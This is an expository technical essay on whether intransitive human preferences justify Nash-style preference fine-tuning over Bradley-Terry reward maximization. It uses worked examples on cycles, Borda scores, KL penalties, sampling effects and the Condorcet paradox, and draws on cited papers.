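# Do Intransitive Human Preferences Justify Game-Theoretic Preference Fine-Tuning?

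## The two training objectives and the argument from cycles

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that people like its answers better. They collect comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to give every answer a score, then train the model to produce answers with high scores.

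A newer family of methods does not score individual answers. It treats training as a contest between two models, where each side wins whenever people prefer its answer, and looks for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a model plays a Nash equilibrium of the game. One recurring argument for this approach is that preferences can form cycles. A majority may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that, since A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. Whether real preferences form cycles often enough to change how anyone should train a model is an empirical question.

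### From comparisons to a score

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how the preference data are collected. For each of many prompts $x$, a language model independently generates two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and a human rater chooses between them. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

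The model here is a policy, written $\pi(y|x)$, which assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A policy can put nearly all its probability on one response or spread it over many, and much of the dispute depends on the fact that it can do either.

The preference probability $P(y \succ y'|x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$ for the prompt $x$. If 70 people in 100 would pick $y$, it is 0.7. The randomness comes from which person is chosen, whether or not any one person's preference varies. The dataset records only individual raters' votes, not the probability itself. Each vote goes to $y$ with that probability.

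To get from votes to scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. It assumes that each response has one score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y \succ y'|x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ equal the difference between their scores. Developers fit the scores by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of each comparison and $y_l$ the loser. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the assumption is true, the fitted probabilities approach the real ones as the dataset grows, but the procedure returns scores even if it is false.

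The second stage trains the policy to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is the reward-maximization objective. Its first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses, and $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight. Without this KL penalty, training could push the policy toward odd text whose fitted scores are too high.

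The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose A beats B with odds of two to one and B beats C with odds of three to one. Scores of $\log 6$, $\log 3$ and 0 for A, B and C fit these odds and imply odds of six to one for A over C. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and $\tau = 1$, the best policy answers A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Halving $\tau$ changes these shares to about 78, 20 and 2 percent. As the penalty weight $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100 percent.

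Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate score model. It still assumes the Bradley-Terry form, and under that assumption it has the same optimum as reward maximization, so the two can be treated together here.

### The same votes as a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) fits a different model to the same votes. This preference model takes the prompt and both responses and predicts the probability that the first response wins. It does not have to give each response its own score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the model's output can be written as one response's score minus the other's.

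A preference probability between responses extends to policies. Draw a prompt, let each policy answer it, and ask who wins; $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the average result. The Nash objective is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For each policy, the formula finds the opponent $\pi'$ that does best against it, then picks the policy that does best against its own strongest opponent. This is a two-player game in which one side receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the other receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The game is constant-sum because the payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Since both players have the same options, neither has a built-in advantage, and the solution wins at least half the time against every policy.

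A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, someone who always plays rock loses to an opponent who switches to paper, and always playing paper or scissors has the same weakness. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each is still a mistake, because paper then wins more often than it loses. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time, because neither can then do better by switching.

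Suppose the options are responses instead of hands, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gets these numbers by averaging three hypothetical people, each with consistent preferences.) A policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to a policy that always answers C. A policy that gives each response a probability of one third wins half the time against any policy. Against a policy that always answers A, it wins half the time when it also answers A, a third of the time when it answers B and two-thirds of the time when it answers C, which averages to one half.

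If one response beats every other, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always give that response. If no such response exists and there are no exact ties, every response loses to some other, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium must then mix responses, even without a KL penalty. In the 60-30-10 split above, by contrast, the penalty alone caused the mixing, which would disappear if the penalty were removed.

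In practice the Nash objective usually carries a penalty too. Munos and colleagues charge both players for straying:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. The guarantee changes slightly, because a rival could now beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time and still score lower after the penalty for its distance from the reference.

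During training, the current policy produces one response, an opponent produces another, and the preference model compares the two to determine the reward. In the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In self-play methods, it is a copy of the current policy. In both cases, the opponent changes as the policy improves. Munos and colleagues identify two differences from ordinary RLHF: the objective uses preference probabilities directly, and it seeks an equilibrium instead of the best reply to a fixed opponent. Identity preference optimization, introduced by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, makes only the first change, maximizing the untransformed probability of beating a fixed policy.

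### Cycles and milder failures of consistency

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines one option as beating another when it wins with probability above one half. A cycle, or intransitivity, is a set of responses in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model in milder ways, without forming a cycle, and these violations are often confused with cycles.

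Weak stochastic transitivity, the minimal condition, requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. If there are no ties, three responses violate it exactly when they form a cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same premises, that the probability of A beating C be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. The intuition is that two steps down in quality should be at least as visible as one. Under additivity, the Bradley-Terry condition, the other two probabilities determine exactly how often A beats C, because the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C.

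One example can show all of them. Let A beat B with probability 0.7 and B beat C with probability 0.6, and vary only how often A beats C.

| A beats C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Additivity | Condorcet winner | Borda scores of A, B, C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | fails (a cycle) | fails | fails | none | 0.55, 0.45, 0.50 | 88% |
| 0.55 | holds | fails | fails | A | 0.63, 0.45, 0.43 | 40% |
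| 0.72 | holds | holds | fails | A | 0.71, 0.45, 0.34 | 2% |
| 0.78 | holds | holds | holds | A | 0.74, 0.45, 0.31 | 0% |

Additivity implies strong transitivity, which implies weak transitivity, so a single true cycle rules out the Bradley-Terry model. But the model can also fail without a cycle, as in the middle two rows, where no scores fit the probabilities exactly.

The last column, the cyclic share, measures how far a set of preferences is from additive. If preferences are additive, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Any nonzero sum is the part that cannot be represented by any set of scores. To compute the cyclic share, we divide this sum evenly among the three pairs, then divide the total of the squared parts by the total of the squared log-odds. The name is a little misleading, since the preferences in the second row have a cyclic share of 40 percent but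 no cycle.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. A is the Condorcet winner in the last three rows, and the first row has none. A response's Borda score is its average win probability against the other responses in the set, so A's score in the first row is the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The Condorcet winner may not have the highest Borda score, even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.55, while B's is 0.675 because B beats C so often.

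The first row also shows that an equilibrium mixture can be uneven. Without a penalty, the Nash policy in that row answers A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and C half the time, although A has the highest Borda score.

### Where the game came from

The idea predates chatbots and grew out of dueling bandits, a problem that Yue and colleagues described in 2009. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. The motivating example was search, where an engine can interleave two rankings of the same results and record how the user responds. This comparison shows which ranking is better more reliably than absolute ratings would.

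Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, objected that this assumption often fails in practice, and that a population's preferences can be intransitive even if every user's are transitive. They proposed using the von Neumann winner instead, a randomized choice that beats or ties every option. Its advantage is that it always exists. If each duel is scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the table of expected results describes a symmetric zero-sum game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) guarantees a mixed strategy that at least breaks even against any other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner.

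Dudík and colleagues also criticized the Borda score because adding identical copies of an option to the set can change which option scores highest. The von Neumann winner is immune to such clones. They were thinking of large collections of policies, many of which behave identically.

Wang, Liu and Jin introduced the von Neumann winner to RLHF theory in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), which reduces finding one to finding equilibria in a class of multi-step games. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), credit them with considering this version of the problem first. In December 2023, Munos and colleagues gave the approach its current name, added the KL penalty, and applied it to a language model that summarizes text. They stated that this experiment was a demonstration and did not prove the method superior.

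They object to Bradley-Terry for "its inability to accommodate the full spectrum of possible preferences", which includes cycles. They are cautious about cycles, saying that whether individual humans have non-transitive preferences is a matter of long-standing research, but they add that a group's average preferences can cycle even if no individual's do. They also make two arguments that do not rest on cycles alone. The first is that a fitted score depends on which responses the training data contained, whereas an ideal preference model does not. The second is that in some situations a mixed equilibrium is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than a policy that always gives the single top-scoring answer.

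Later papers state the argument from cycles more strongly. Kaufmann and colleagues write that preference cycles can occur, and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) says human preference "can be non-transitive". Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues write in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that real human judgments "often violate" transitivity. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calls both aggregated human judgments and AI judges "routinely intransitive". Yet Munos and colleagues and the last three of these papers all cite the same 1969 paper, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

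### Four claims inside the argument

The argument that preferences cycle, so fine-tuning should use a game-theoretic objective, depends on four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Real preferences cycle. For a fair number of prompts, there must be responses whose preference probabilities run in a circle. The claim also has to say whose preferences it means. One person's choices, the pooled choices of a crowd, and the verdicts of an AI judge (a language model asked to choose the better of two responses) could each behave differently.

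2. The cycles exceed noise. Votes are a sample, and close contests produce circles by accident. Take three responses that people like equally well, and collect an odd number of independent votes on each pair. The three majorities can fall in eight equally likely patterns, and two of the eight are cycles. A quarter of such triples would therefore look intransitive with no real intransitivity behind them.

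3. A fitted score loses something that matters. A Bradley-Terry model must get some pairs wrong when preferences cycle. The damage may be slight if the errors are small, or if the cycle sits among poor responses while a single better one beats them all. Nor does a bad fit count as evidence of a cycle, because additivity can fail without one.

4. The policy trained on the Nash objective is different, and better. A cycle alone does not ensure even the difference. With three responses in a perfectly balanced cycle, equally common in the data, the fitted scores are equal; if the reference policy is also even across the three, both objectives settle on the same one-third mixture. "Better" needs a yardstick as well. The equilibrium promises at least an even contest with every rival, as judged by a learned preference model that has errors of its own, and practical training only approximates that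 equilibrium. Whether people would rather have the resulting model is a separate thing to measure.

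## Calculations showing when the two objectives choose different policies

Given the exact preference probabilities for a prompt, we can calculate which policy each objective favors without training anything. The four small cases below do this, ranging from preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly to preferences that form a true cycle. The two objectives already favor different policies in the second case. Numbers without a named source are original calculations from the formulas.

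Let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty in reward maximization and $\tau$ its weight in the Nash objective. The symbols differ because the same weight has very different effects in the two objectives.

### Additive preferences without a penalty

In the earlier example, A, B and C have scores of $\log 6$, $\log 3$ and 0. Without a penalty, the reward-maximizing policy always answers A. The Nash policy does too, because A beats both alternatives.

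The same reasoning works for any number of responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest score beats every other one, so it is the Condorcet winner and both objectives choose it. The choice of objective would make no difference to the ideal result if preferences were additive, the policy could take any form, and developers used no penalty, but in practice they nearly always use one.

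### Additive preferences with a penalty

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the Nash counterpart to the reward-maximization solution shown earlier. With separate penalty weights, the two are

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RM}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{Nash}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{\mathrm{Nash}})/\tau}.$$

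Both objectives start from the reference policy and raise the probability of better responses. Reward maximization does this based on a response's score, which can be arbitrarily large, while the Nash objective uses its chance of beating another response sampled from the Nash policy itself, which cannot exceed 1.

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and A's score is 3 higher, so A beats B 95.3 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, reward maximization gives A odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, so the resulting policy answers A 95 percent of the time. The Nash policy's odds depend on how much more often A beats the policy than B does. With two responses, this difference is always $P(A \succ B) - 1/2$, here 0.453, whatever mixture the policy plays. With $\tau = 1$, the odds are therefore $e^{0.453}$, or 1.57 to 1, and the Nash policy answers A 61 percent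 of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a developer who wanted the Nash policy to favor A more strongly could lower $\tau$. At $\tau \approx 0.151$, the Nash policy also gives A odds of 20 to 1. But a value of $\tau$ that makes the two policies match at one score gap does not make them match at others.

| Score gap | A beats B | Reward maximization, β = 1 | Nash policy, τ ≈ 0.151 |
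|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 : 1 | 4.6 : 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20 : 1 | 20 : 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 403 : 1 | 27 : 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,026 : 1 | 27 : 1 |

The Nash policy favors the better option more strongly than the other policy does when the difference is small, but less strongly when it is large. Its odds of choosing A stay below 28 to 1 however much better A is, because A's win rate can't exceed 100%.

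This can change which response a model usually gives. Suppose the score gap is 6, so nearly everyone prefers A, but the reference policy favors B by 100 to 1, perhaps because B is a more common kind of answer. Reward maximization produces a policy that answers A about 80 percent of the time, while the Nash policy answers B about 79 percent of the time. The two policies differ even though the preferences are perfectly consistent.

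Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the unbounded score as a weakness of reward maximization. Raising a response's win probability from 99.3 to 99.8 percent adds as much to its score as raising it from 50 to 73 percent, which may not be what anyone wants. If one response always wins, the score gap is infinite, and the policy gives the other response zero probability however large the penalty's weight. This can happen by chance in small samples. When 80 percent of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that reward models in practice underfit such data, so the penalty still has some effect. Direct preference optimization trains no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection.

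Identity preference optimization maximizes the probability of beating a fixed policy. When there are two responses, it gives the same odds as the Nash policy, because A's advantage over B is 0.453 against any opponent. A developer who only wanted to stop large scores from overwhelming the penalty could therefore use bounded win probabilities without computing an equilibrium.

Bounding also has a drawback, because it discards information about how strongly people feel. In an example from Vojnović, one agent with a quarter of the total influence scores a response 6 points above its rival. The other agents, with three quarters of the influence, prefer the rival by 1 point. Averaging their scores favors the first response, by 1.5 to 0.75. Averaging win probabilities favors the rival. A win probability can exceed one half by at most 0.5, so the agent with the strong preference adds at most a quarter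 of that, 0.125, to the first response's side, while the others add about 0.17 to the rival's.

Ordinary RLHF fits one score to everybody's pooled votes instead of averaging separate scores like this. In this example, that score would also favor the rival, because a vote does not record how much the voter cared. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, where a score learned from comparisons gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

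Munos and colleagues constructed a different example to show that maximizing a score can conflict with winning comparisons even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. It has a weak response with a score of 0, a middling one with $\log 2$ and a strong one with $\log 9$. If the policy can take any form, always giving the strong response is best on both counts. But suppose the policy can only give the strong response if it gives the weak one twice as often. The highest average score then comes from answering weakly two thirds of the time and strongly one third, which averages 0.73. Always giving the middling response averages 0.69. Yet the middling response beats that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons:

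$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99}.$$

The strong response's high score raises the average, but in a comparison it counts as only one win, however high the score. Munos and colleagues point out that a heavy KL penalty on part of the policy's decision could impose roughly this constraint. The margin is half a percentage point, so the example shows that the two objectives can conflict but gives little indication of how large the conflict is.

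### Preferences with no cycle that still do not fit a score

So far the scores have been correct. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which no correct scores exist, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. A beats B and C 59.9 percent of the time each, and B beats C 88.1 percent of the time, so the majorities rank A first, B second and C third.

The log-odds of these three results are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. Under additivity, the log-odds of A over C would be 2.4, so A would beat C about 92 percent of the time. Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. A may be much better than C in a way that takes effort to notice, while the difference between B and C is easy to see. For instance, B and C might be similar enough to compare line by line, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either.

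A developer can still fit scores to these data. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A beats C | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B beats C | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The policy that maximizes reward without a penalty therefore always answers B, although people prefer A to B. The Nash policy always answers A, which people prefer to both alternatives.

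When training penalizes movement away from an even reference policy, reward maximization with these fitted scores favors B over A at every value of $\beta$. The Nash policy favors A, the majority favorite, only when $\tau$ is below about 0.67. With a heavier penalty, the Nash policy stays close enough to the reference, and so answers C often enough, that B's strength against C outweighs its weakness against A, and B gets slightly more probability than A.

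#### Why the fit favors B

The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair is equally common, this gives one equation for each response $i$:

$$\sum_{j} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j} P(i \succ j).$$

Including the comparison of $i$ with itself in both sums adds one half to each side. The left side then depends on $i$ only through $r_i$ and increases with $r_i$, so a response with more total wins has a higher fitted score. Total wins and Borda scores give the same ranking, so the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score. Here the Borda scores are 0.599 for A, 0.641 for B and 0.260 for C, and B ranks first because it beats C by a wide margin.

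*Distributional Preference Learning* first gave this result for preference learning. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the proof without regularization and links RLHF to a much older literature on voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward models fitted to mixed groups of raters inherit the Borda count's tendency to pass over some Condorcet winners.

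*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies the same pattern in games using Elo, the chess rating system, which assumes the Bradley-Terry form. In its family of examples, the best player beats both others with probability $\gamma$, and the second player beats the third with probability $\delta$. Elo ranks the second player first when $\gamma$ is close to one half and $\delta$ is close to one. If every pair plays equally often, the Borda rule shows that this error occurs exactly when $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$. For $\gamma = 0.599$, that means $\delta$ above about 0.80. No value of $\delta$ can cause the error once the best player wins at least two thirds of the time, so within this family a fitted score misranks the majority favorite only when that favorite wins by modest margins.

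#### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The Borda result assumes that every pair appears equally often, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may fail otherwise. Real preference datasets rarely meet this assumption, because the language model that generates the responses produces some far more often than others.

Munos and colleagues prove a more general version. If both responses in each comparison come from the same policy, the fitted model correctly predicts how often each response beats a random draw from that policy. As before, it follows that the scores rank responses by their win rate against that policy.

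In Xing's example, A wins 9.9 percentage points more often than B does against either A or B, but 28.2 points less often against C. A therefore scores higher than B exactly when C makes up less than about 26 percent of the sampled responses, however the rest divide between A and B. When all three are equally common, C's share is 33 percent and B comes first. If a slightly better model produced C only 20 percent of the time, A would come first, even though people's preferences were the same.

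This also means that a second round of data collection can correct the error. With the fitted scores above, an even reference policy and $\beta = 1$, reward maximization gives a policy that answers A 40 percent of the time, B 45 percent and C 15 percent. If developers collect new comparisons from that policy and fit the scores again, A gets the highest score because C is now rare enough.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs transitive preferences for which the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. It also shows that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some sampling distribution puts it first, and the proof constructs such a distribution by sampling better responses more often. The theorems concern identity preference optimization, but with a uniform reference policy that method, like Bradley-Terry,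 ranks responses by win rate against the sampling policy, so the conclusions about rankings apply to Bradley-Terry scores too. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the order is correct for every sampling distribution. Xing's example violates this condition because A beats C less often than B does.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers in general, whether or not the responses come from one policy. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors:

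$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \text{constant} + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true preference} \,\|\, \text{fitted preference}\big)\Big].$$

Here $Z$ is a fixed positive number, and each pair is weighted in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset, so a pair that never appears has no direct influence on the scores. The fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences on the pairs that raters saw.

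Pukdee and colleagues also found that preference data satisfy Bradley-Terry automatically when the preferred response always comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. Some developers build datasets this way, labeling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers without collecting human judgments. A good Bradley-Terry fit to such data is not evidence that human preferences are additive, because the collection method guarantees the fit.

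#### Evidence that real contests behave this way

An invented example with three responses does not show that additivity fails in practice when preferences have no cycles. The best evidence on this comes from games, where the same two players meet far more often than people vote on the same two answers.

Bertrand and colleagues replaced the single Elo rating with two numbers for each player, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. The log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ are then

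$$v_i v_j (u_i - u_j).$$

If every $v$ is positive, the stronger player always has the advantage and no cycle can occur. The results are additive when all the $v$ values are equal. A player with low consistency gets results closer to even against everyone, losing more often to weaker opponents and less often to stronger ones. Xing's three responses fit this form exactly. One solution gives A strength 4 and consistency 0.1, B strength 1.33 and consistency 1.5, and C strength 0 and consistency 1. A is the strongest but the least consistent, and a single score cannot represent both.

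Bertrand and colleagues fitted this model to more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and more than 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. For chess, once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other, every consistency value was positive, so the fitted model had no cycles. The StarCraft results were less clearly transitive, even with a threshold of 200 games. The researchers still conclude that both games are transitive. For human play, they analyzed only the largest component of the results, so smaller cycles could remain in the rest.

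Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested additivity more directly. For most of their datasets, they estimated ratings from one part of the results, then checked whether adding those ratings to a Bradley-Terry model improved its predictions for the rest. If the model were correct, the added ratings should not help. They did help, and the paper rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets, which included chess, Go, tennis and human votes on chatbots. In the sports and games, this may be partly because players improve or decline over time, which also violates the model's assumption of fixed scores.

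Even so, Elo often made better predictions than more flexible systems that can represent cycles. In tennis, its average prediction error was 0.624, against 0.637 for a system with several numbers per player and 0.682 for one that tracked each pair's record. The flexible systems did better in Hearthstone, a card game with only 27 competitors in the data and thousands of games for each. Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sparse data. A flexible system has less built-in error, but it needs many more games to benefit from that. Replacing a reward model with a preference model involves the same trade-off, since a language model can produce an enormous number of responses and raters see each pair once or not at all.

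### A true cycle

In the last case, A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time and C beats A 60 percent of the time. If every pair is equally common, the Borda scores are 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.50 for C. The fitted scores are 0.42, −0.42 and 0, so reward maximization without a penalty always chooses A. The fit predicts that A beats C 60 percent of the time, but C actually beats A 60 percent of the time. It also predicts the wrong winner between B and C.

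The Nash policy depends on each pair's margin above one half, which is 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, each response's share of the policy is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets one sixth, B one sixth and C two thirds.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against an even mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
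| Always C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always answering A wins 60 percent of the time against an opponent who chooses evenly among the three answers, but only 40 percent of the time against one who always answers C. The Nash mixture wins exactly 50 percent of the time against any opponent. It gives up some of A's wins over B to do better against C. Which policy is better depends on whether the average or the worst opponent matters more, and that cannot be determined from the preference probabilities.

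The choice of pairs matters here too, but a second round of data no longer fixes the problem. In Xing's example, fresh comparisons led back to the majority favorite, and this cycle has none. A has the highest score when the sampled responses are evenly divided. If training then moves the policy almost entirely to A, B becomes rare, and the next fit puts C first because C beats A. Once the policy answers C nearly all the time, the next fit puts B first, and the one after that puts A first again. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training with identity preference optimization can oscillate like this under cyclic preferences when each update is large and most new data come from the current policy. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

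A cycle can also have no effect on either policy. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats each of the other three 60 percent of the time. Its Borda score is 0.60, ahead of A's 0.57, so both objectives choose D. If D won only 55 percent of the time, the Nash policy would still choose D, but reward maximization would choose A, which would have the higher Borda score at 0.58.

The two objectives can therefore choose different policies even when preferences contain no cycle. If a Nash-trained model answers differently from a reward-trained one, the cause could be the different effect of the penalty, preferences that are transitive but not additive, or the mix of responses in the training data. These explanations would remain possible even if people clearly preferred the Nash-trained model's answers. To find out whether preferences cycle, researchers would need to have people compare three or more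 responses to the same prompt with one another, and collect enough votes on each pair to know which response the majority prefers.

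## Group preferences that cycle although every member is consistent

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, now called the Condorcet paradox, in 1785. Suppose three types of annotator judge the same three responses to a prompt.

| Annotators | Share | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
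| Type 1 | 40% | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Type 2 | 35% | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Type 3 | 25% | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | | A, with 65% | B, with 75% | C, with 60% |

Each of these annotators could give the responses scores that match their own choices, but no set of scores matches the majority's choices. Only one type disagrees with the majority in each comparison, so the cycle lasts as long as each type makes up less than half of the population, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes. If type 1 grew to 55 percent, A would beat both alternatives.

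If every pair is equally common in the data, B has the highest Borda score, so a policy trained to maximize reward without a penalty always answers B, although 65 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Because the preferences cycle, the Nash policy without a penalty mixes all three answers, giving A 50 percent of the time, C 30 percent and B 20 percent.

The Condorcet paradox is a better reason than individual inconsistency to expect cycles in pooled annotation data. Careless errors don't create a majority cycle. If every annotator picks the wrong response in 20 percent of comparisons, a 65 percent majority shrinks to 59 percent but remains a majority. Some annotators may have circular preferences, but those who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A cancel out those who go around the other way, so many of them would have to share a direction to produce a majority cycle. The paradox can arise from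 disagreement among consistent people alone, and developers can expect such disagreement whenever they hire a varied group of annotators.

Disagreement produces a cycle only when it follows a particular pattern. The three rankings missing from the table weaken the cycle, and if all six were equally common, every contest would be a tie. The strength of such a cycle is also limited, because each consistent person agrees with at most two of its three majority preferences. The three winning percentages therefore add up to at most 200, so at least one is no higher than 67. The earlier cycle of 90, 60 and 60 percent adds up to 210, so consistent rankings alone could not have produced it.

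### How likely a cycle is when rankings are random

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when scores can represent a group's majority preferences. They require only that the response a majority prefers has the higher score, by any amount, which is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry condition. They prove that if there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the responses can be ordered so that each beats all the later ones, and any scores that decrease along that order meet the requirement.

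The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, and a Bradley-Terry fit may still miss them, as it did in Xing's example.

Checking groups of three is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

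They then calculate how likely a cycle is if each labeler ranks all the responses independently and every ranking is equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With at least three labelers and $n$ responses,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The chance of a cycle therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

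The proof divides the responses into separate triples: the first three, the next three and so on. Under impartial culture, the way a labeler orders one triple reveals nothing about how they order another, so the triples cycle independently. Three labelers can rank a triple in $6^3 = 216$ equally likely ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, which is a chance of 1 in 18. The chance that none of the separate triples cycles is therefore

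$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}.$$

The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44 percent among 30 responses, 85 percent among 100 and 99.7 percent among 300. The true chances are higher, because the proof uses only 10 of the 4,060 possible triples among 30 responses.

Annotators don't rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler ranks the responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights stay within a fixed range, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences accurately.

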